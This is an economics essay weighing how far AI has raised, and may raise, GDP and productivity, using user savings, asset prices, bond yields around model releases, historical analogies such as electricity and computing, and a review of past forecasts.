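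Most AI services are inputs to other products, so none of this is an effect on GDP. A law firm that gets 39 times as much AI may still give the same advice to the same clients. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final output. They don't claim that GDP statistics are wrong by that much.

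That bound also depends heavily on which year's prices the calculation uses. AI GDP was about 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024, so growth of 2,658 percent is worth 9 percent of GDP at 2024 prices but 0.8 percent at 2025 prices. The national accounts use an average of the two calculations, which works well when prices change by a few percent but is hard to interpret when they fall by more than 90 percent.

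Users' savings are a better starting point. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that users spent about $68 billion on AI services in 2024. Getting the same services for 94 percent less would save them $64 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP. Users also gain from using more, and if lower prices caused all the growth in use, the total gain would be about $300 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. Both figures assume that better test scores are worth as much to users as an equivalent price cut. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, so the true gain is probably nearer the lower figure.

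Revenue gives a rough lower bound on what AI is worth to its buyers, since a firm that pays $100 for it presumably expects at least $100 of benefit. Reported revenue leaves out free chatbot use, but Korinek and McKelvey's method includes it because free users also take up computing time. However, their revenue figure of $164 billion for 2025 is the estimated cost of running the models multiplied by 1.5, so it isn't independent evidence of what customers pay.

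### Using financial data to find missing output

Many companies give away apps in exchange for users' data. If a company gives away an app it would otherwise sell for $5 because the user's data are worth $5, GDP leaves out the $5. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, estimate that including this value would have raised US GDP by about 3 percent in 2003 and 6 percent in 2018.

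In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms use data to predict things like demand, and better predictions lead to better products. The economists can't observe how much firms know, so they infer it from how accurately listed companies forecast their own sales. The model defines a firm's knowledge as one divided by its expected squared forecast error, so halving that squared error doubles the firm's knowledge. The economists also use the relationship between companies' market value and their research spending to estimate how much it costs a firm to start using more data.

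They choose the last three parameters so that the model matches three facts:

- the path of US real GDP from 2003 to 2018
- an official estimate that firms invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003
- a survey finding that firms cut investment by 7.5 percent when economic uncertainty rises by one percentage point

The investment response determines what a better forecast is worth. If firms hardly reacted to uncertainty, they would gain little from reducing it, and their data would have little value. The paper equates the $72 billion that sets the starting value with 0.25 percent of GDP, but US GDP in 2003 was about $11.5 trillion, which makes it 0.6 percent. This discrepancy has little effect on later estimates, because the influence of the starting value almost disappears within five years. If data are assumed to lose value at the constant 6.6 percent a year that accounting rules imply,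 their estimated value falls by about half.

So the 6 percent rests mainly on companies' forecast errors and one estimate of how investment responds to uncertainty. Nobody observed what customers' data were worth. Farboodi and Veldkamp also checked whether forecasts had improved because business became more predictable, and found that companies' earnings had become more volatile.

The 6 percent is output that the existing economy produces but GDP leaves out. It also includes the value that data from 2018 will have in later years. The effect of having data at all is a separate calculation. In the same model, GDP in 2018 would have been 22 percent lower with no data.

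### What $10 trillion of share value implies

A company's shares are worth its expected future profits, discounted because investors want a return for waiting and for taking risk. If profits grow at a constant rate forever,

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose AI has added $10 trillion to the value of American companies. The extra annual profit that would justify this increase is $10 trillion multiplied by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate.

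| Discount rate minus growth rate | Extra annual profit | Share of a $31 trillion GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| 4 points | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| 6 points | $600 billion | 1.9% |

Nobody can directly observe the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of profits, and it can change without any news about AI. If investors become more willing to take risks and the gap narrows from 4 points to 3.5, shares rise by 14 percent even though expected profits are the same. Profits that start later must also be larger to justify the same share prices. With a discount rate of 8 percent and growth of 4 percent, profits that start ten years later have to start at about $860 billion. If GDP also grows by 4 percent a year in dollars, that will be 1.9 percent of GDP, compared with 1.3 percent if the profits start now.

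Extra profit can be much larger than the gain in GDP. An AI company may take its customers from another software company, whose profits then fall. A firm that replaces staff with software may earn more only because it pays less in wages. American companies also earn profits from operations abroad, which add to their share prices but not to US GDP. But competition can pass most of a technology's benefits on to users. A firm that pays $20 for a tool that saves it $100 gains $80 that doesn't appear in the toolmaker's profits.

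In the middle row of the table, the profit is $400 billion. If half of it comes at the expense of rivals, and 40 percent of the rest comes from abroad, the GDP gain is about $120 billion, or 0.4 percent. If instead all of the profit is new and American, and US users gain another $3 of output for each $1 of profit, the GDP gain is $1.6 trillion, or 5.2 percent. Investors could be right about profits in both cases, so share prices can't do much to settle whether AI will raise GDP by half a percent or by 5 percent.

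### The interest-rate test

Interest rates depend less on which companies earn the profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would already be very high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In the simplest model,

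real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption ÷ σ)

where σ is people's willingness to shift spending between years. (This σ has nothing to do with substitution between tasks.) Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 percent a year then implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, since there would be no point in saving.

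In the blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Their evidence on growth and interest rates comes from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about 0.5. This supports the theory that higher expected growth raises real rates, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

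The US ten-year real yield, the annual return above inflation on a ten-year government bond, was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*. With Chow and colleagues' settings, this yield implies consumption growth of 1.9 percent a year, an ordinary rate.

Investors could still think explosive growth is possible. Suppose growth is 2 percent for eight years and then 30 percent for two. The formula gives a ten-year real yield of about 8 percent if investors are sure this will happen, and 3.0 percent if they are sure growth will stay at 2 percent. If they see a 10 percent chance of the first outcome and a 90 percent chance of the second, the yield is 3.4 percent. That 0.4-point difference would be hard to detect among everything else that affects bond yields.

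A rise in yields is equally hard to interpret. The ten-year real yield has risen 1.3 points from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. If growth expectations were the only cause, and yields rise 0.5 points for each point of expected growth, investors would now expect growth to be about 2.5 points a year higher, and hardly anyone thinks they do. However, Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that by one measure, expectations of stronger growth have been the main driver of the recent surge. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that data-centre investment pushes rates up, though weak housing investment offsets this for now.

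Robin Brooks, an economist who blames government deficits for high long-term yields, uses as a natural experiment the sharp fall in AI shares in early November 2026, which followed fears of tighter rules for data centres. If AI investment had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that they barely moved. This is only weak evidence against AI as the main cause, because it covers one week.

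### When higher growth doesn't raise interest rates

The test also works only if extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this might not happen if AI creates new goods that people badly want. If a treatment that adds ten healthy years will go on sale in 2035, people may save more for it, however rich they expect to be. One reply to the blog post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* concedes this weakness but notes that new goods have historically only partly offset the falling value of extra consumption. So low rates remain some evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon.

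A more damaging objection is that the gains may be unevenly shared. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, models an economy in which AI can do most human labour and shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Other people have good reason to save in safe bonds, because their incomes may fall. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. If this is right, low interest rates are compatible with expectations of very fast growth.

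The same theory makes share prices harder to interpret. Higher growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. At σ = 0.5, each extra point of growth raises the interest rate by 2 points, so the gap between the two in the share-price formula widens and shares become less valuable. At σ = 2, the interest rate rises by only half a point and shares become more valuable. Chow and colleagues cite estimates of σ both above and below 1. They also note that a company that developed transformative AI might be taken over by a government, or might not be publicly traded.

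### What happens to yields when labs release models

Changes in yields around AI news avoid some of these problems, because deficits and inflation don't usually change on the day a lab releases a model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts that yields would rise if good news about AI raised expected growth.

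To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that changes this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. The evidence is weaker with 30 days on either side, where the figure is 13 percent. For the shorter window, the figure is 8 percent in a test that accounts for labs timing releases in response to one another.

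They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved later. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, because an unrelated cause would have to coincide with both the release dates and the changes in AI forecasts. But share prices showed no clear response, even at Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which could be because outside testers had early access. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

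Even if the result is real, its meaning is unclear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's.

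Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fall because AI improves the government's finances. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. On this view, a 0.1-point fall in yields means that expected growth rose by about 0.014 points. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the same fall means that expected growth dropped by about 0.05 points, so the two interpretations imply opposite effects of AI on growth.

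Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the government-finance explanation. The cost of insuring against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, although it should have fallen if the debt had become safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Faster AI progress alone does not easily explain this difference.

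These studies do suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI. They don't provide a growth forecast that a modeller could use.

### Updating a model with live data

Current costs and use are much better suited to a model. Live calibration means replacing a model's inputs whenever new data arrive, instead of fixing them once. Suppose a modeller uses the task formula with a labour share of 0.6, and these (invented) inputs change over six months:

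| | June | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work AI affects | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Fall in the logarithm of cost | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| TFP gain | 1.08% | 1.21% |

Higher adoption adds 0.22 points, and the smaller saving subtracts 0.09. Readers can see why the estimate changed and object to one input without rejecting the rest. This is an advantage over a forecast that people keep citing for years after its inputs are out of date.

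Adding share prices would make the estimate much less stable. If the $10 trillion in the earlier example fell by a fifth in a month, the implied profit would fall from 1.3 to 1.0 percent of GDP, even if AI use had not fallen. Averaging prices over a quarter reduces daily noise, but it doesn't correct the error if investors have been too optimistic for years. Share prices also affect consumer spending, but that effect is separate from their use as evidence of expected profits.

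Live results are also hard to reproduce. If a model downloads the latest prices each time it runs, two people who run it a month apart will get different answers, and neither can tell whether the data or a mistake caused the difference. Saving a dated copy of the data with each result solves this, and Soto and colleagues do so by attaching a data file to their note. Dated versions also let readers see how a result changed between revisions. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered five labs' releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 points. The later version used a different set of labs and a longer period, and it also found a fall.

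More frequent data can't show what GDP would have been without AI, because every price comes from the economy that has AI. Two economists who assume different baselines will still estimate different effects, even if they update everything else daily.

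## Estimates by analogy, and how past forecasts turned out

Economists can estimate AI's effect without modelling it, by assuming that it will raise productivity as much as electricity or computers did. They measure how much faster productivity grew while the older technology was spreading, choose a date for AI's boom to start, and add the same amount to growth in the years that follow.

### From electricity to AI

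Aghion and Bunel made two estimates by analogy, separately from their task-based calculation. They subtracted the growth rate of labour productivity in the years before the boom from the rate during the boom.

| | Before | During | After | Boost (during minus before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Computing in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

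Aghion and Bunel assume that AI's productivity boom will follow the same delay as electricity's, which was about thirty years. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one long shaft drove every machine. The gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange the machines more efficiently. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay puts AI's boom in the 2020s. Aghion and Bunel assume it starts in 2024 and lasts a decade. The extra growth then stops, leaving productivity above its path without AI by about 8 percent if the boom matches computing's, or 14 percent if it matches electricity's.

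This method is attractive because history includes the new products, reorganised firms and extra capital that the task formula leaves out. Its drawback is that history also includes everything else that happened in those years. Aghion and Bunel dropped 1914–1920 to exclude the First World War and the rebuilding after it, but Europe was still rebuilding well into the 1920s.

Other choices of period would have been just as reasonable. Comparing each boom with the slower years after it gives a boost of 1.7 percentage points for electricity and 1.2 for computing. Aghion and Bunel also write that the American acceleration lasted from 1995 to 2005, although the boom period they use runs to 2007. If growth had already dropped to 1.0 percent in 2006 and 2007, it averaged 2.4 percent over the previous ten years, which makes the boost from computing 1.0 points instead of 0.8.

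The choice of country matters even more. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer found in 2008 that labour productivity growth in western Europe fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1973–1995 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. The same subtraction gives an effect of −0.9 points for computing in Europe. Computers surely didn't cause this slowdown, so something else must have, and other factors could equally account for part of the American boom. Aghion and Bunel compare their results with France's expected productivity growth of 0.5 percent a year. A French forecaster who applied Europe's −0.9 points to that figure would conclude that AI will make productivity fall by 0.4 percent a year.

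The starting date is flexible too. Thirty years from the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012 is 2042.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that Aghion extrapolated from earlier revolutions to get a boost of 0.7 percentage points a year. But that figure matches the result of the task formula, while the analogies gave 0.8 and 1.3. The two methods give similar answers, but the agreement means little because reasonable changes to the inputs can move either estimate by more than a point.

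The choice of analogy also determines whether a forecast treats the boost to productivity growth as temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it led to many further inventions. The microscope also had a longer effect, because it made research more effective. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

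Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, estimate growth under two such analogies. Without AI, income per person in their model grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100. With AI, it grows by about 2.1 percent if AI resembles computing and 4.1 percent if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. AI therefore adds either 0.3 or 2.3 percentage points, and nobody can yet check which analogy is right. Ye and colleagues sensibly treat the two estimates as bounds.

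### Four headline forecasts

Large round numbers about new technologies often come from consultancies and banks. Four of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with events. Three are for AI, from PwC (2017), McKinsey (2018) and Goldman Sachs (2023). The fourth, Analysis Group's *The Potential Global Economic Impact of the Metaverse* (2022), is for the metaverse, a planned network of shared virtual worlds.

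| Forecast | Effect on world GDP | Method | Condition | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PwC | Up to 14% in 2030 | Statistical estimates fed into a model of the world economy | Firms and consumers take up AI at the assumed rate | PwC |
| McKinsey | About 16% by 2030, or 1.2 points a year | Simulation of adoption, investment and competition | About 70% of companies adopt at least one kind of AI | McKinsey |
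| Analysis Group | 2.8% in the tenth year of adoption | Analogy with mobile phones | The metaverse spreads and raises GDP as mobile phones did | Meta |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% over ten years | Adding up the work AI could automate | Adoption becomes widespread | Goldman Sachs |

The PwC and McKinsey forecasts still have four years left, but growth would have to rise sharply for them to come true. If AI has added almost nothing to world GDP so far, reaching 14 percent by the end of 2030 would take about 3.3 extra percentage points of growth in each remaining year, more than doubling the current rate of around 3 percent.

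Companies may already have adopted AI as widely as McKinsey's forecast assumed. Almost 90 percent of organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey regularly use AI, though only a quarter of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey do. If the higher figure is right, adoption came sooner than McKinsey expected but the growth hasn't followed, probably because a company can adopt "at least one kind of AI" and hardly use it. McKinsey has meanwhile become more optimistic. In 2018 it forecast $13 trillion, and Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites a later McKinsey figure of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year.

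Goldman's ten-year forecast period begins only once adoption is widespread, and later in 2023 the bank said it expected a measurable effect on US GDP to start in 2027. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists have since looked for early signs and found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. These findings are consistent with the forecast, but almost any result would be until someone specifies how much adoption counts as widespread.

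### When the condition fails

Analysis Group calculated that the metaverse could contribute $3 trillion to world GDP in 2031 if adoption began in 2022. Adoption on anything like the scale of mobile phones has not begun, so the claim that a metaverse as successful as the mobile phone would add 2.8 percent to GDP remains untested.

A conditional forecast fails if its condition holds and the result doesn't appear, or if the forecaster presented the condition as likely and it didn't hold. Analysis Group's $3 trillion estimate was for a metaverse that evolved "like prior successful technologies", which assumes success. By that standard, the mistake was to treat the estimate as a guide to what would happen. If one in ten technologies promoted as the next mobile phone (an invented probability) succeeded on that scale and the rest added nothing, the average gain would be 0.28 percent of GDP, a tenth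 of the headline figure.

Meta later published regional estimates, including up to 2.4 percent of GDP for the United States by 2035, while investors were questioning its spending on the metaverse, according to Kitco's *Metaverse could contribute up to 2.4% of US GDP by 2035* (2023). A company that needs to justify an investment has an obvious reason to pay for an estimate that assumes the investment works. That incentive doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but it favors analogies with technologies that succeeded over ones that failed, such as 3D television.

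The same objection applies to comparing AI with electricity, but less strongly, because AI has been widely adopted, unlike the metaverse. Well over a third of American workers already use generative AI in a given week.

### A test of trade models

Few economists have gone back to check a large model's predictions in detail. The best-known check concerns the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994 and removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had predicted its effects with applied general equilibrium models. In these models, the modeller divides each economy into industries, sets the model to reproduce trade in a chosen year, then cuts the tariffs and recalculates prices, production and trade.

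Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* summarises the predictions of four modelling teams. The teams predicted that NAFTA would bring Mexico a gain in economic welfare worth 2 to 5 percent of GDP, the United States about 0.1 percent, and Canada nothing.

Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared three of the most prominent models of NAFTA with what happened to trade, and found that they had "drastically underestimated" its impact. One model implied that Canada's exports would grow by about 4 percent relative to its GDP, but they grew by more than 50 percent. The models also did badly at predicting which industries' trade would grow most.

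Much of the growth came in goods that the three countries had barely traded before. The models could hardly predict this, because they scale up existing trade. If lower tariffs raise imports of a product by 20 percent, imports of $1 million grow to $1.2 million, and no plausible tariff cut would raise them to $100 million. Hulten's theorem has the same weakness with new goods, because it weights productivity gains by existing sales, and new goods have none.

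Modellers can fairly reply that they predicted the effect of NAFTA alone, while actual trade also reflected Mexico's currency crisis of 1994–95 and other changes in the 1990s. In a talk described by the Dallas Fed, Kehoe also defended the models, arguing that they can do a good job, as with Spain's entry into what is now the European Union. He blamed their errors on economists' poor understanding of international trade. However, the Spanish model did best once its builders added the other shocks of that year, such as the fall in oil prices, which a forecaster would also have to predict.

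Kehoe's test is unusually careful, but it covers only trade, which customs officers record. It can't check the predicted welfare gains, or show whether Mexico gained 2 percent, 5 percent or some other amount, because nobody observed North America without NAFTA.

Trade models are a fair guide to models of AI's effect on GDP because the two work in much the same way. Modellers calibrate them to the present, borrow elasticities from other studies and then simulate a change. Trade modellers had the easier job because they knew from the treaty how far each tariff would fall and when, whereas AI modellers have to guess the size and date of the change. Trade models also make predictions for many industries, so a test can show where they went wrong, while a GDP estimate is a single number. The trade models' predictions were too low, but that is no reason to think the AI models' predictions are too.

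### AI in the productivity data

American productivity growth has picked up. Marketplace (2025) reports that productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 1 to 1.5 percent since the early 2000s. It grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The latter rate is 0.6 to 1.1 points above the old average, close to the boost that Aghion and Bunel predicted from 2024.

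The match is probably mostly luck, since the pickup mostly predates current AI, as Carollo and colleagues found. There are several other candidates:

- Firms have invested in many kinds of automation as wages and other costs rose. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, considers this a major source of the growth since the pandemic. He heads the St. Louis Fed and calls himself an AI optimist.
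- Firms are working their staff and equipment harder. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Fed research that attributes much of the improvement to this and to higher investment.
- The workforce has changed. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary jobs, both of which removed workers with below-average output.

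Average productivity can rise while the economy shrinks if less productive workers stop working. Suppose 90 workers produce 100 units each and 10 produce 50 each, for an average of 95. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises by 2.5 percent to 97.4, although no remaining worker produces more and total output falls by 2.6 percent.

The case that AI is raising productivity is strongest in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per worker in the sector rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 7.7 percent a year since 2010. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in technology industries had risen while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large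 contribution (Fortune, 2026).

This could matter for the whole economy even though the sector has only 1.8 percent of jobs. By the St. Louis Fed's figures, its output per worker is about four times the national average, so it produces roughly 7 percent of real GDP. If the sector's productivity grew 6 points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. But data centres employ few people, so building more of them raises output per worker even if AI doesn't speed up anyone's work. The 0.4 points would include the effect of investing in AI as well as the effect of using it.

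Comparisons across industries are less encouraging. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the gap is not new. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main analysis that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives report gains, but the measured gains are smaller.

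### What the data can reject

Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Musalem gives annual rates of 1.6 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports 3.6 percent for the third. Musalem's staff used a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and estimated a 25 percent chance that it was in a fast period in early 2026. The stronger figures since then would presumably raise that estimate.

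A rough calculation shows how long an effect takes to stand out. Suppose growth varies from year to year by about 1 point (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists know the underlying trend exactly. An effect is distinguishable from chance when it is about twice the uncertainty in the average, so

years needed ≈ (2 × 1 ÷ effect in points)²

An effect of 1.5 percentage points a year takes about two years to detect, and one of 0.8 points takes about six. An effect of 0.1 points takes 400 years, so in practice aggregate data will never confirm or refute it. The Congressional Budget Office assumes an effect of this size, which would leave output 1 percent higher by 2036, according to the Canadian bank BMO.

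| Estimate | What it implies by late 2026 | Verdict so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu; Congressional Budget Office | A gain of 0.2 to 0.3% | Too small to see |
| Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios | GDP paths a few tenths of a percent apart until mid-2026 | Can't tell them apart |
| Goldman Sachs | Nothing measurable before 2027 | Not yet tested |
| Aghion and Bunel, by analogy | A gain of 2.2 to 3.6% since the start of 2024 | Doubtful |
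| Jones and Tonetti's computer version | Growth of more than 4% a year since 2020 | Rejected |

The main reason to doubt the analogy is that workers report that generative AI saves about 2.2 percent of all work hours. Even the smaller boost, 0.8 percentage points a year, would require nearly all of that time to have become extra output, unless investment in data centres made up the difference.

BMO reports that in November 2025 Anthropic's researchers thought current AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year as adoption spread, and that they cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a few months later. If AI were already adding the full 1.8 points, everything else would have contributed only 0.3 points of the past year's 2.1% productivity growth, far below the usual rate. The data are therefore evidence against an effect of that size today, but not against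 one in the 2030s.

Fast productivity growth over a decade wouldn't show that AI caused it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on whether US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson, who is optimistic about AI, bet that it will, but he could win because of automation that has nothing to do with AI.

Weak productivity growth today is also poor evidence about growth in later years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Aghion and Bunel date the start of the American computing boom to 1996, nine years later.
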